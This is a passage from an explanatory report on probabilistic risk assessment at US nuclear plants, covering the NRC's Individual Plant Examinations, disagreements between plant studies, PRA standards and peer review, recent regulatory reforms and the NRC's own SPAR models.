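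The choice of computer program could matter even more. Susquehanna's owner first used a program called MAAP to model what would happen after the core began to melt, and calculated a 30% chance that the molten fuel would break through the reactor vessel. It later switched to BWRSAR, a program developed for the NRC, and the calculated probability fell to 1%. In the new program, operators had about four hours to get water into the vessel, rather than about one, and needed less than a tenth of the flow. A third program, MELCOR, gave nearly the same timing as BWRSAR for a blackout, which is some support for the lower figure.

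Omissions could also make one group of plants look safer than another. The oldest boiling water reactors had lower estimated frequencies of some kinds of accident, partly because they have isolation condensers, which cool the reactor without electric pumps and appeared more reliable than the systems that replaced them. But some of these reactors' licensees had generally ignored the possibility that pump seals would leak, which would make the condensers ineffective.

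Estimates of human error were particularly hard to compare. If a boiling water reactor's high-pressure pumps fail, low-pressure pumps can replace them only after the pressure in the vessel has come down. An automatic system can lower the pressure, but emergency procedures at most plants directed operators to block it and lower the pressure by hand. About 80% of the submittals for boiling water reactors listed this step among the important human actions. Accidents involving a failure to lower the pressure made up between 1% and 44% of a plant's core damage frequency.

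An invented example shows how much the probability of operator error matters. Suppose a reactor needs its operators to lower the pressure once in 1,000 years. If they fail once in 100 attempts, this sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years. If they fail once in 10,000 attempts, the same sequence with identical equipment damages the core once in 10 million years.

Camp and colleagues compared the failure probabilities that licensees had assigned to this action. Some of the differences had good reasons. Among the high values, one at Limerick in Pennsylvania was for rescuing an automatic system that had already failed, and one at Nine Mile Point 1 in New York was for an unusual way of lowering the pressure. A fairly low value at Cooper in Nebraska was for a slow accident that gave the crew up to four hours. But even mid-range values differed by a factor of about 30 to 100, and some of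 that gap had no obvious explanation. Susquehanna's lowest value was far below the others, and Camp and colleagues attribute it directly to the method its analysts used.

They also warn that agreement between studies does not prove accuracy. If several analysts assume that their own plant is average in training, procedures and control-room layout, they will produce similar numbers without having examined any of those things. They concluded that many licensees had not done high-quality work on human error.

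The structure of a model could affect whether an operator error appeared important. In a rare accident where the control rods fail to stop the reaction, operators have to prevent the automatic system from lowering the pressure. Some analysts assumed that failing to do so would always damage the core. Others assumed that a second failure would also have to occur, and some left the action out of their models. Licensees' estimates of how much time operators would have to start injecting boron, which stops the reaction, ranged from one minute to 45 minutes.

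Kukielka and Jebsen objected instead to excessive pessimism. They thought it could hide the benefit of better training, just as it would have hidden the value of Susquehanna's diesel changes. The draft of NUREG-1560 had attributed Susquehanna's low core damage frequency to "optimistic modeling", and they replied that their approach had exposed problems which the owner then fixed. But they agreed that PRA results were extremely sensitive to assumptions about human error and common-cause failure. They thought better quality control could not solve this, because the problem was the limits of what anyone could know about such events.

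### Plants that should have matched

Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, tested the studies by comparing plants that he thought should have similar risks. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri came from the same Westinghouse blueprints. In Callaway's study, the leading cause of core damage was a burst pipe that flooded Room 3101, which contained electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has a Room 3101 with similar contents, but its analysts calculated that a flood there was one-tenth as likely to damage the core. The two plants' estimates for a small leak from the reactor differed by a factor of 20.

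This is the most damaging of his comparisons, because it affects which of the plant's weaknesses an owner would address first. An engineer at Callaway had much stronger grounds to start with Room 3101 than one at Wolf Creek. Lochbaum attributes the difference to methods and assumptions but doesn't identify a particular one, and plants with the same blueprints can still differ in their procedures and later modifications.

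Indian Point 2 and 3 are much weaker evidence. The reactors stand side by side in New York and had different owners, and the calculated core damage frequency was 27% higher for Unit 3 than for Unit 2. The two units' analysts divided the work between event trees and fault trees differently. Kukielka and Jebsen dismissed a 19% change in another result as trivial given the uncertainties in a PRA, and 27% is not much larger. One type of leak was 89% more likely at Unit 3, which is still less than a factor of two.

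The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) owned both Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which had the same basic design. On the figures Lochbaum gives, Watts Bar's original core damage frequency was about nine times Sequoyah's, although he also describes the ratio as 13. TVA then recalculated the Watts Bar figure as one in 12,500 reactor-years, about twice Sequoyah's and just inside the NRC's benchmark. Lochbaum suggests that TVA adjusted its assumptions until it got an acceptable answer, but he doesn't say what it changed, so he hasn't shown that the revision was improper. His Sequoyah figure comes from a 1998 document and the original Watts Bar figure from a 1994 one, so part of the gap may reflect changes in methods over those years. Even so, the fourfold fall in TVA's estimate for Watts Bar gives little reason to trust the original figure.

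Lochbaum's last case compares a model with experience, which is a better test than comparing two models, since both can agree and be wrong. Boiling water reactors have a backup system that injects a liquid to stop the reaction if the control rods fail. Susquehanna's analysts estimated that it would fail once in 16,666 attempts. Lochbaum calculated that at this rate, routine tests at all 35 American boiling water reactors would reveal one failure every 40 to 119 years. He quickly found three reports of disabled systems from 1996 to 1998 in NRC records, including one at Susquehanna.

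The comparison is rough, because other plants may have used less optimistic estimates, and a system that its owner reports as inoperable might still work in an emergency. But at Big Rock Point in Michigan, workers dismantling the plant discovered that a severed pipe had disabled the system for at least 13 years. The models generally left out hidden faults of this kind. They assumed that engineers had designed and built the plant correctly, although licensees reported more than 3,500 design errors between 1985 and 1994. In January 1999 the NRC's head of research told the Commission that leaving out design failures was "a recognized weakness". He argued that a design fault is either there or not, so it is hard to treat as a random event.

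Three years before Lochbaum's report, Kukielka and Jebsen described each examination as a "snapshot" of one plant's equipment, procedures and training, and of the methods analysts had at the time. They expected later studies to give different results as the methods improved and owners made repairs. They also thought the final figures mattered less than the work of examining the plant. Together, these points are a reasonable answer to Lochbaum's complaint about unequal totals, but they explain less well why the Wolf Creek and Callaway studies disagreed about which weaknesses mattered most.

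### Whether the studies could support wider decisions

The NRC was moving towards risk-informed regulation when it wrote NUREG-1560. Under that approach, risk estimates would help decide what plants had to do. Part 4 of NUREG-1560 considers whether the examinations were good enough for that use. It describes what a good PRA should contain, from the choice of initiating events to peer review, and compares the examinations as a group with that description. Kukielka and Jebsen quote the draft summary as concluding that a study would have to "meet standards" before anyone used it beyond its original purpose.

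The examinations defined core damage in substantially different ways, as described in Part 4, and much of their work on human error was poor. Most did not estimate harm to people outside the plant, so it was difficult to compare them with the NRC's goals for public health. The examinations also assumed that the reactor was running at full power, so they left out accidents that begin while it is shut down. The description of a good PRA in Part 4 left out those accidents too, along with fires and earthquakes, so a study could meet that description and still omit a large part of the plant's risk.

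The summary called for standards that did not yet exist. According to a regulatory guide that Lochbaum quotes, the NRC still had no formal PRA standard in 1998 and had not endorsed an industry one.

Lochbaum wanted the agency to stop relaxing safety requirements based on these studies until their faults had been corrected. He gave the example of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, whose owner had received permission to test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. Kukielka and Jebsen thought it impractical to wait for perfect quality. Plants were already using their examinations to comply with NRC maintenance requirements and to rank valves by importance, and the two engineers expected standards to develop through repeated use and peer review.

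The two positions are easier to reconcile if the accuracy a study needs depends on the decision it supports. A rough study can be enough to show that a pump needs attention, because an engineer can then inspect it. Letting a plant test a valve less often calls for a more accurate study, because the change weakens a safeguard and nobody may notice an error in the study until the valve fails. In 2002 the NRC similarly advised anyone who wanted to use the external-events studies for a new purpose to consider first whether the studies' aims, detail and assumptions suited it.

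## How one-time studies became maintained models

A plant risk study describes the plant as it was when the analysts stopped collecting information. By October 1997, about a year after the NRC had expected to finish reviewing the Individual Plant Examinations, many of them were "out of date", Callan (1997) told the Commissioners in *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan*. NRC staff had been briefing inspectors on the examinations since June 1995 but had stopped giving briefings on individual plants. Inspectors would need the licensees' current probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) where they could get them.

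The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), a guide to judging whether a PRA is good enough for a regulatory decision, lists three reasons why a plant's estimated risk changes. Equipment becomes more or less reliable, the owner changes the plant or how it runs, and analysts find better methods. The examinations themselves made models go out of date faster by prompting changes to plants. For example, Calvert Cliffs added valves so that maintenance on one pump no longer disabled both, which made any model without those valves wrong.

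Even a very thorough risk study goes out of date. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, July 2026) presents some of the results of the NRC's own Level 3 PRA of a site with two reactors. The model represents the site as it was in 2012, so FLEX, the industry's programme of backup equipment and procedures for extreme events, appears only in a side calculation. Anyone who used such a model to rate how serious a generator failure was would overlook backup equipment that the plant now has.

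### Who has to maintain a PRA

Most American reactors have an operating licence under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which their owners obtained after a separate construction permit. A newer reactor can instead have a combined licence under Part 52, which covers both construction and operation. In the text in force in July 2026, section 50.71(h), part of eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports*, imposes a duty to maintain a PRA only on holders of combined licences. Each holder must:

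- develop a Level 1 and a Level 2 PRA by the scheduled date for first loading fuel;
- upgrade it every four years until the plant permanently stops operating;
- extend it to all initiating events and all modes of operation by the time it applies to renew the licence.

Until that last deadline, the PRA must cover only the events and modes for which an NRC-endorsed standard existed a year earlier. The required scope therefore grows as the NRC endorses standards for more events and modes. But a first licence lasts up to 40 years, so if the NRC endorses no standard for accidents that begin during shutdown, a licensee can leave them out of the required model for decades.

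Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only American power reactors operating under combined licences, which require their holders to maintain a PRA. The NRC has no such general rule for the other reactors, but their owners maintain PRAs too. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a Nuclear Energy Institute report, describes a PRA model for each plant. Licensees kept these models mainly because the NRC offered them something in return.

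### What a licensee could gain

In 1995 the Commission issued a policy statement encouraging the use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data could support it. PRA was to complement traditional engineering analysis, not replace it. The statement created no duty, but it showed licensees that the NRC would consider arguments based on risk.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, set out how to make such an argument. A licensee that wants to change the terms of its licence estimates how much the change would add to the core damage frequency. The guide sets fixed limits on that increase.

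| Estimated increase in core damage frequency | NRC's normal response |
|---|---|
| Less than one in a million per reactor-year | Considers the change, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| Between one in a million and one in 100,000 | Considers the change only if the plant's total is below about one in 10,000 |
| More than one in 100,000 | Does not normally consider the change |

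Passing this test is not enough, because the NRC also looks at safety margins and at whether several independent layers of protection remain.

The middle row gives a licensee a reason to model the whole plant. To show that its total core damage frequency is below one in 10,000, it has to account for fires, earthquakes and shutdown as well as pipe breaks. This caused difficulty for Comanche Peak in Texas, one of the first plants to try the approach. Its owner wanted to use risk estimates to plan routine equipment tests. Callan reports that NRC staff and contractors spent five days in July 1997 checking the PRA against a draft of the guide. They found missing success paths, thin documentation of human error, optimistic assumptions about repairs, and no failure data from the plant itself. They thought the owner could deal with these weaknesses, but the core damage frequency would approach one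 in 10,000 once the analysts added external events and shutdown, so the NRC gave the application extra scrutiny.

Other uses of PRA offered more specific benefits.

| Use | What the licensee gained | What its model had to support |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance rule (section 50.65) | More maintenance while the reactor runs, and shorter refuelling outages | An assessment of the risk of taking equipment out of service |
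| Longer repair times (Regulatory Guide 1.177) | More time to repair equipment before the reactor must shut down | An estimate of the added risk, plus a way to avoid dangerous combinations of unavailable equipment |
| Risk-informed treatment of equipment (section 50.69) | Lighter requirements for safety equipment that contributes little to risk | A peer-reviewed PRA that can rank equipment, with other analysis for hazards it omits |
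| Risk-informed fire protection (section 50.48(c)) | An alternative to prescriptive fire rules | A fire PRA, the plant's total risk, and the difference from a plant that follows the prescriptive rules |
| Risk-informed pipe inspection (Regulatory Guide 1.178) | Fewer inspections of unimportant welds, and less radiation exposure for workers | Pipe failures, which an ordinary PRA does not model in detail |

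The maintenance rule is compulsory, although it does not require a PRA. By the end of September 1997, NRC inspectors trained in PRA had completed 36 inspections of the methods licensees used to judge when they could safely take equipment out of service. The other four uses are voluntary, but a licensee that adopts one can take on a continuing obligation.

A plant's licence limits how long the reactor may run while an important pump or generator is out of service for repair. In the 1990s, for example, a group of owners of Combustion Engineering reactors asked for longer limits. The NRC agreed in principle, provided each licensee committed in its operating limits to a programme for managing the risk of each combination of unavailable equipment. A plant may be able to do without either of two pumps but not both, so somebody has to check before a crew takes the second out of service. That check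 is unreliable if the risk model no longer matches the plant.

The NRC adopted section 50.69 in 2004, after the South Texas Project had tried a similar scheme for quality assurance. The project's owner had to revise its programme in response to NRC questions before the staff prepared their evaluation in 1997. A licensee that chooses to use section 50.69 may relax special requirements for a safety-related valve that hardly affects risk, but it has to tighten requirements for an ordinary pump that significantly affects risk. It must then review plant changes and operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages, and update the PRA as appropriate. A plant under Part 50 therefore has no general duty to maintain a PRA, but takes one on if it uses section 50.69.

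The fire option produced the most visible physical changes. NEI reports that about half of American plants applied to use it and that almost all those that switched made modifications that reduced their core damage frequency. The models for these applications had to go well beyond the fire studies of the 1990s, in which many licensees had little confidence. Under the NRC's 2020 guide, analysts identify the cables that important equipment depends on, estimate how often fires start in each area, and allow for damaged cables that send false signals. About half of the plants that switched reported lower overall risk than under the prescriptive rules. Others reported increases within the limits of Regulatory Guide 1.174. By NEI's account, the combined risk of the plants that switched fell by roughly 50%.

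Some people were dissatisfied with these exchanges. In *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, Kee and Johnson assess how well various uses of PRA served the industry and the NRC. They conclude that the regulator's role in reviewing a company's risk analysis conflicts with the owner's role in some narrow but important areas, particularly design decisions.

### A common standard

A team of specialists spent most of a week on the Comanche Peak review, which covered one application at one plant. The NRC could not review every request this way, and it had no agreed definition of an adequate PRA. In June 1997, NRC staff met the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) to discuss new standards. At a workshop that August, industry representatives asked what counted as a "quality PRA". By then, ASME was assembling a committee from the NRC, national laboratories, universities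 and industry to write a PRA standard.

ASME published its standard in 2002. In February 2009 it issued an expanded version jointly with the American Nuclear Society (ANS), and the NRC still endorsed that version, with some exceptions, in its 2020 guide. The ASME/ANS standard covers accidents that begin at full power, including those caused by fires, earthquakes, winds and floods. It follows them through core damage to a large early release of radioactive material, one that happens before people nearby can take protective action. It specifies what a PRA has to include, but analysts choose the method.

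For each part of the analysis, such as human error or failure data, the standard has a few general requirements and a longer list of supporting ones. Reviewers grade the PRA against each supporting requirement, using capability categories from I to III. A higher category requires more detail, more data from the plant itself and more realistic modelling. A PRA can reach Category II on one requirement and only Category I on another, so it does not receive an overall grade. The NRC expects Category II, which represents current good practice, to be enough for most decisions. Category I is sometimes enough for a particular requirement, but the analysis for a change to pipe inspections must include pipe failures that even a good ordinary PRA leaves out.

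One example of the grading is the treatment of the signal that starts an emergency pump when water in the reactor runs low. *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013) quotes the standard's requirements. In every category, analysts must consider a missing signal as one way the pump can fail. They may leave a component out of the model if it is at least 100 times less likely to fail than the least reliable component in the same chain of equipment, provided both failures have the same effect. For example, if the pump fails once in 100 attempts, they could omit a valve that fails once in 20,000.

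Categories II and III also require analysts to model the systems that generate the signal. The model has to include the low water level that triggers the signal and any other signals that can permit or block the pump's start. A Category I model could represent all of this as one event with one probability.

The extra detail matters most where the same circuit starts several pumps, because one fault can then disable them all. Schroeder and colleagues describe an earlier study of such instrumentation and control faults in the NRC's plant models. The most important ones contributed about 30% of the core damage frequency at Brunswick 1 in North Carolina, but only 2% at Arkansas Nuclear One's second reactor. So a simplification that is harmless in one plant's model could hide a leading cause of core damage if applied elsewhere.

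Some of the original studies were also of little use under the standard. Most licensees had used a seismic margin study in the IPEEE, but the NRC does not accept one as the earthquake part of a PRA because it does not estimate the frequency of accident sequences.

### Peer review and open comments

For the original examinations, the NRC asked licensees only for an independent in-house review. Groups of reactor owners then developed a peer-review programme, and the Nuclear Energy Institute sent the programme's written procedure to the NRC in April 2000. In August 2002, the institute submitted draft guidance on using those reviews to show that a PRA met the new ASME standard.

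Under the NRC's 2020 guide, nobody should review work that they or their current supervisor performed or supervised. Reviewers also need experience doing the kind of analysis they are checking. They examine the methods and assumptions, compare the model with the plant's design and procedures, and walk through the plant where its layout matters. They also compare the results with those of similar plants. That comparison would have given reviewers a reason to ask why flooding in Room 3101 looked ten times as dangerous at Callaway as at Wolf Creek.

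These conditions still allow engineers from one nuclear company to review another's PRA. This is partly unavoidable, since few people outside the industry have built a plant PRA. But reviewers who learned the same habits as the engineers who built the PRA may approve a doubtful assumption that they would have made themselves.

Reviewers record their comments as "facts and observations". Under the standard, a licensee can use the PRA before resolving them all, but it has to work out how each open comment affects the decision at hand and correct the model where necessary. For example, a poor estimate of flood damage may not matter for a request about a diesel generator's repair time, unless the flood could reach the generator. The licensee can also have an independent team confirm that a comment has been resolved, so that NRC staff don't have to examine the point again.

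A change to a PRA needs further peer review only if it alters the analysis substantially. The NRC's guide distinguishes maintenance, such as adding recent failure data, from an upgrade, such as adopting a method that the plant's reviewers have not seen before. An upgrade requires a peer review of the affected parts only. If the method is entirely new, reviewers must first assess the method itself. A licensee cannot use the method in licensing applications while any serious comment remains open, unless the NRC examines it and decides otherwise. Without the distinction between maintenance and upgrades, a licensee would have to pay for a review every time it replaced a number, which would give it a reason to update less often.

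Regulatory Guide 1.200 links the standard and the reviews to NRC decisions. The agency issued it for trial use in February 2004 and revised it in 2007, 2009 and 2020. When a licensee follows the guide, NRC staff concentrate on the PRA's key assumptions and the problems that peer reviewers found, rather than reviewing the underlying PRA in depth. This saves specialists' time, but it means the NRC relies on reviewers it does not employ. Greg Bowman, an NRC manager, told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 2020 that the guide was "foundational" to the agency's confidence in PRAs. Compliance is voluntary, but a licensee that takes another route has to convince the staff separately.

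The guide could not solve every problem in 2004 because several parts of the standard did not yet exist. The Commission had called for a phased approach in December 2003, and in July 2004 the staff presented a plan to define the quality that each current or expected use required and a process for reaching it. The NRC would keep making risk-informed decisions with the available methods until the necessary guidance was ready. This avoided the complete halt to relaxations that Lochbaum had wanted until the original studies were corrected, but it meant that some decisions would rest on models the NRC expected to improve.

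### Why core damage estimates fell

NEI reports that the average core damage frequency of American plants has fallen by a factor of ten since the early 1990s. As the industry's lobby group, it has an interest in showing that plants are safe and that risk-informed regulation works. It acknowledges that better models account for part of the fall, so the average alone can't show how much the plants themselves improved.

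To isolate one part of the improvement, NEI ran the NRC's models of six plants with current data and then with older NRC data on how often accidents start and equipment fails. It left the models' structure unchanged. The table gives frequencies in core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years.

| Reactor type | Older data | Current data | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse, four coolant loops | 9.80 | 1.45 | 6.8 times |
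| Babcock & Wilcox | 7.46 | 2.12 | 3.5 times |
| Combustion Engineering | 6.58 | 1.28 | 5.1 times |
| General Electric BWR/4 | 1.27 | 0.47 | 2.7 times |
| General Electric BWR/5 | 1.26 | 0.40 | 3.1 times |
| General Electric BWR/6 | 4.55 | 1.00 | 4.6 times |

The average improvement was a factor of 4.3. If these six plants are typical, fewer initiating events and more reliable equipment explain that much of the tenfold fall, leaving a factor of about 2.3 for everything else. That remainder includes new equipment, new procedures and changes to the models, which NEI does not separate. Model changes can also raise an estimate, for instance by adding accidents that an earlier study left out. The evidence therefore supports a real improvement of several times, but gives no precise figure for the effect of better modelling.

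The NRC models and data make this more persuasive than a comparison of the industry's own totals. It is weaker evidence for NEI's further claim that risk-informed regulation caused the improvement, because NEI compares two periods and has no group of plants that went without such regulation. Some of the improvement also came before either section 50.69 or the fire option existed. The median American plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none in 2000. NEI also credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to raise its own standards.

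However, equipment spent slightly more time out of service for testing and maintenance, mainly because licensees used their new freedom to work on it while the reactor was running. In NEI's calculation, the fall in failure rates more than made up for this.

### What the recent reforms change

Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, gave the NRC nine months to propose its revised regulations and eighteen months to finish them, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The second deadline was 23 November 2026. The measures published by August 2026 expand the uses of PRA much more than they expand the duty to maintain one.

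The most important completed change is Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that appeared on 30 March 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* traces it partly to the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in 2019, before the order. *Navigating Nuclear*, a K&L Gates article on Mondaq, describes PRA as central under Part 53 but largely complementary under Parts 50 and 52. A company that chooses the new route therefore makes PRA part of the basis for its licence. But Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the route is optional, so Part 53 places no new PRA duty on a plant that keeps its Part 50 licence.

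Guidance on the quality of risk assessments is also less settled for unfamiliar reactor designs. The NRC first issued its guide for reactors not cooled by ordinary water in March 2022, for trial use. The revised version, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), came out in August 2026 and is also for trial use.

A much broader proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would affect existing plants. Under section 50.59, a licensee can make some changes without NRC approval if they cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The proposal would let licensees use numerical risk results to show that a change meets this standard. New sections 50.220 and 52.220 would let them propose risk-informed alternatives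 to prescriptive requirements. Both options would be voluntary. The package was still a proposal in August 2026, when the NRC answered questions about it at a meeting described in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

Upkeep of a PRA at a Part 50 plant would still depend largely on the PRA's value to the plant's owner. The new uses would make an up-to-date model more valuable. But licensees have paid for good models partly to escape costly prescriptive rules, and if the NRC relaxes those rules for everyone, an owner can get the same relief without a model.

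## The regulator's own plant models and their use in rating findings

The NRC has its own model of every operating plant, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model, so it doesn't have to use a licensee's PRA to judge that licensee's mistakes. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, builds the models and keeps them up to date.

### From near-accidents to plant models

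The NRC first needed such models to study near-accidents. In its Accident Sequence Precursor program, analysts take a real problem at a plant and estimate how likely it was to end in core damage. Under the definition in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a precursor can be an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, or a period when safety equipment was unavailable or degraded, even if no initiating event occurred.

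After an initiating event, analysts set its probability to 1 and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed, which is called the conditional core damage probability. At the imaginary plant with two diesel generators, a loss of grid power leads to core damage with a probability of 0.003 × 0.1, or three in 10,000. If one diesel had been out of service that day and the other failed once in 20 attempts, the probability would have been 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200. Nobody is hurt in either case, but the second event comes much closer to an accident.

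In the early 1980s, analysts did this work with two sets of simplified event trees, according to the NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013). Two sets could not capture the differences in cooling water, electricity and ventilation that explained much of the variation between plants in the Individual Plant Examinations (IPEs). During the 1990s, Idaho National Laboratory replaced the two sets with plant-specific models. *When Model Meets Reality* (Ma, 2013) dates the SPAR models to 1995, though the laboratory had developed their method for estimating human error a year earlier. The simplified trees eventually became full Level 1 PRAs.

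By 2015 the NRC had 75 models for 99 reactors, since one model can represent two similar reactors at the same site. All of them covered accidents that begin inside the plant at full power. According to the NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, only 22 also covered fires and external hazards, and 18 of those drew on the licensees' IPEEE studies and other available information. So an NRC estimate of earthquake risk in 2015 could depend partly on 1990s work that the agency had reviewed but never verified.

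### Common trees, pooled data and standard errors

All SPAR models share the same conventions for building event trees, naming components and representing failures, so an NRC analyst can assess a valve at one plant and then a generator at another without first learning a new set of conventions. Standardisation also makes the models easier to compare than the IPEs were. If two SPAR models give different risk estimates for a flooded room, the reason is more likely to be a real difference between the plants than a difference in how two analysts modelled them. But a mistake in the shared conventions can affect every model.

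SPAR fault trees are generally less detailed than those in licensees' PRAs. But the NRC's modelling has been more advanced in some areas, including common-cause failure, the recovery of electrical power and accidents that start with the loss of a shared service such as cooling water.

The models normally use industry-average failure rates, whose sources St. Germain (2014) describes in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*. American plants report equipment failures to a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In 2014 the database covered more than a million devices, about 140,000 of them key components. Engineers at Idaho select the relevant records and classify each failure in the terms a PRA needs, and a second engineer checks every entry. Data on initiating events come from the reports that licensees must file with the NRC.

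Pooling the data gives analysts enough failures to count, whereas the records of Susquehanna's four diesels alone may have contained too few. Using an average also prevents a licensee from lowering its estimated risk by pointing to a few good years. But the average understates the risk at a plant with badly maintained pumps and overstates it at a very carefully run one, so analysts can substitute a plant's own data when the case warrants it.

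Human errors are harder to count, so the models use a standard method called SPAR-H. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) traces it to 1994, with revisions in 1999 and 2003. SPAR-H separates diagnosis (working out what has gone wrong) from action (carrying out the response). The analyst starts with an error probability of one in 100 for diagnosis or one in 1,000 for action, then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as the time available, stress, training and the quality of the procedures. High stress, for example, doubles the probability of error.

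SPAR-H also accounts for dependence between errors. A crew that has misread the situation once is likely to base its next decision on the same mistaken belief. If the analyst judges the dependence to be high, the probability of the second error rises to about one half, however small it would have been by itself. Two analysts can still disagree about how stressful a situation was, but each has to record a judgment by choosing from listed options, so the source of a disagreement is easier to trace than it often was in the IPEs.

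Analysts run the models in SAPHIRE, a program Idaho National Laboratory developed with support from the NRC and NASA. SAPHIRE calculates the core damage frequency from the event trees and fault trees. To study a broken generator, an analyst marks it as failed and runs the model again.

### Why a regulator wants its own model

SPAR models let NRC analysts change an assumption and see how the result changes, which the NRC's reviewers of the IPEs couldn't do because they had no working models. This matters particularly for rating findings, because a licensee whose generator has failed has an interest in a low estimate of the damage. Wald explains that the NRC uses independent models partly to check the utilities' analyses.

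The NRC also uses the models when it reviews proposed licence changes, decides on safety issues that affect many plants, and considers requests for temporary relief from a licence condition, according to *The NRC's SPAR Models* (2008). After a serious event, the agency estimates the conditional core damage probability to help decide how large an inspection team to send.

Spain's nuclear regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear, built its own models for similar reasons. Herrero-Otero, Meléndez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Application Of The Generic And Specific SPAR-CSN Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* that a licensee's model contains so many assumptions that a regulator can hardly do sound analysis with it. The regulator and the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid first built a generic model of a Westinghouse reactor with three coolant loops, then adapted it to one Spanish plant.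 Both versions have the same 14 main event trees, cover the same 18 systems, and use SPAR-H and published American failure data.

The Spanish team ran two real incidents through both versions.

| Incident | Generic model | Plant-specific model | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake cuts off grid power at North Anna in Virginia, and one emergency diesel later stops | 1.7 in 10,000 | 3.3 in 10,000 | The plant-specific model includes the failure of room coolers |
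| A steam-driven feedwater pump fails after an automatic shutdown | 1.2 in 100,000 | 3.1 in 100,000 | The plant-specific model gives related operator errors a higher probability |

The figures are conditional core damage probabilities. They don't estimate the risk at North Anna, because the plant-specific model represents a Spanish reactor. In the pump incident, almost all of the difference comes from one pair of operator errors, which the plant-specific model gives a probability about 3.5 times as high as the generic version does. Herrero-Otero and colleagues conclude that the two versions agree, and the results are of the same order of magnitude. But a regulator that used the generic version to rate findings would sometimes get a different grade because that version leaves out a cooler.

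### Checking the NRC's models

In 2005 the NRC compared the SPAR models with licensees' PRAs during visits to plants. For internal events, about 80% of the SPAR core damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the licensee's figure. The NRC attributed most of the differences to its use of industry averages where licensees had used data from their own plants. In some cases, a few important assumptions produced a large gap.

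This is good agreement by the standards of the IPEs, but about one model in five still differs by more. Two models can also produce similar totals but differ in which equipment matters, and a rating depends on the equipment. The NRC's later comparisons therefore include the leading combinations of failures and the importance of individual components, if the licensee volunteers its results. These comparisons help modellers correct mistakes, but they also make the two models less independent, since the modellers may adopt a licensee's assumption to close a gap.

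In 2006, six years after the NRC began rating findings under its new oversight system, its Inspector General examined the agency's use of PRA. The resulting report recommended a formal, written process to keep the models representative of the plants, stricter control over software versions and a full test of SAPHIRE. The NRC issued a quality assurance plan for the models that September, revised its handbook for analysts and later released a new version of SAPHIRE that had been independently tested.

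Teams that included industry experts then reviewed two SPAR models, one for each main type of reactor, against the ASME/ANS standard. The quality assurance plan dates the reviews to 2009, while the later status report dates them to 2010. The reviewers praised the models' structure and software, and found them suitable "to provide a check on the utility PRA" and to prompt questions about it, within the limits of Idaho's access to data and resources. Their endorsement did not extend to settling disputed ratings, although the NRC concluded that the models were an efficient tool for that too. Reviewing two models can reveal faults in the structure they share with the rest, but not errors specific to one of the other models, such as a missing valve.

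The NRC holds SPAR models to a lower standard than the PRAs that licensees use to change their licences. Under its quality plan, the NRC aims for Capability Category I, not the Category II that licensees generally need, and accepts that a standardised model won't meet every Category I requirement. It justifies this by saying that it uses SPAR models mainly to sort and prioritise problems. That is sensible for a first screening, but less convincing when the NRC uses the result to put a plant under extra inspection. The analyst is, however, supposed to check that the model matches the plant before using it for a particular case.

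Keeping the models current also takes scarce staff time. In 2015 the NRC aimed to significantly update 10 to 12 models a year, a pace that would cover all 75 in six to eight years. It completed six that year because of limited resources. It made smaller changes to another 30 or so for a particular finding or event, so analysts often corrected a model only when they needed it.

Ma, who works at Idaho National Laboratory, compared the Fukushima accident with a SPAR model of an American boiling water reactor similar to Units 2 and 3. The NRC had extended a few of its models to Level 2, which follows an accident into the containment. Ma found a path through this model that matched much of what happened: a severe earthquake, loss of grid power, failure of the emergency diesels, loss of cooling and finally damage to the containment. The model also distinguished the rapid accident at Unit 1 from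 the slower ones at Units 2 and 3, where steam-driven pumps kept injecting water for many hours.

The model matched events less well after the cores had begun to melt. It did not represent how hydrogen explosions affected the buildings or how venting the containment affected the release of radioactive material. It classified all three releases as large and early, but evacuation of the area was reportedly complete about 18 hours after the earthquake, while Unit 3's release began at about 46 hours and Unit 2's began later still. Authorities had ordered the evacuation because of Unit 1, and the model covers only one reactor at a time.

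Ma concludes that the model is robust. The comparison does support the model's list of accident paths, at least up to core damage. But Ma knew what had happened and looked for branches that fitted, so the comparison is little evidence that the model's frequencies are right. The model has a branch on which the diesels fail, but that doesn't show that analysts would have given a realistic probability to a wave that disabled nearly all of them at once.

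### How a finding gets its colour

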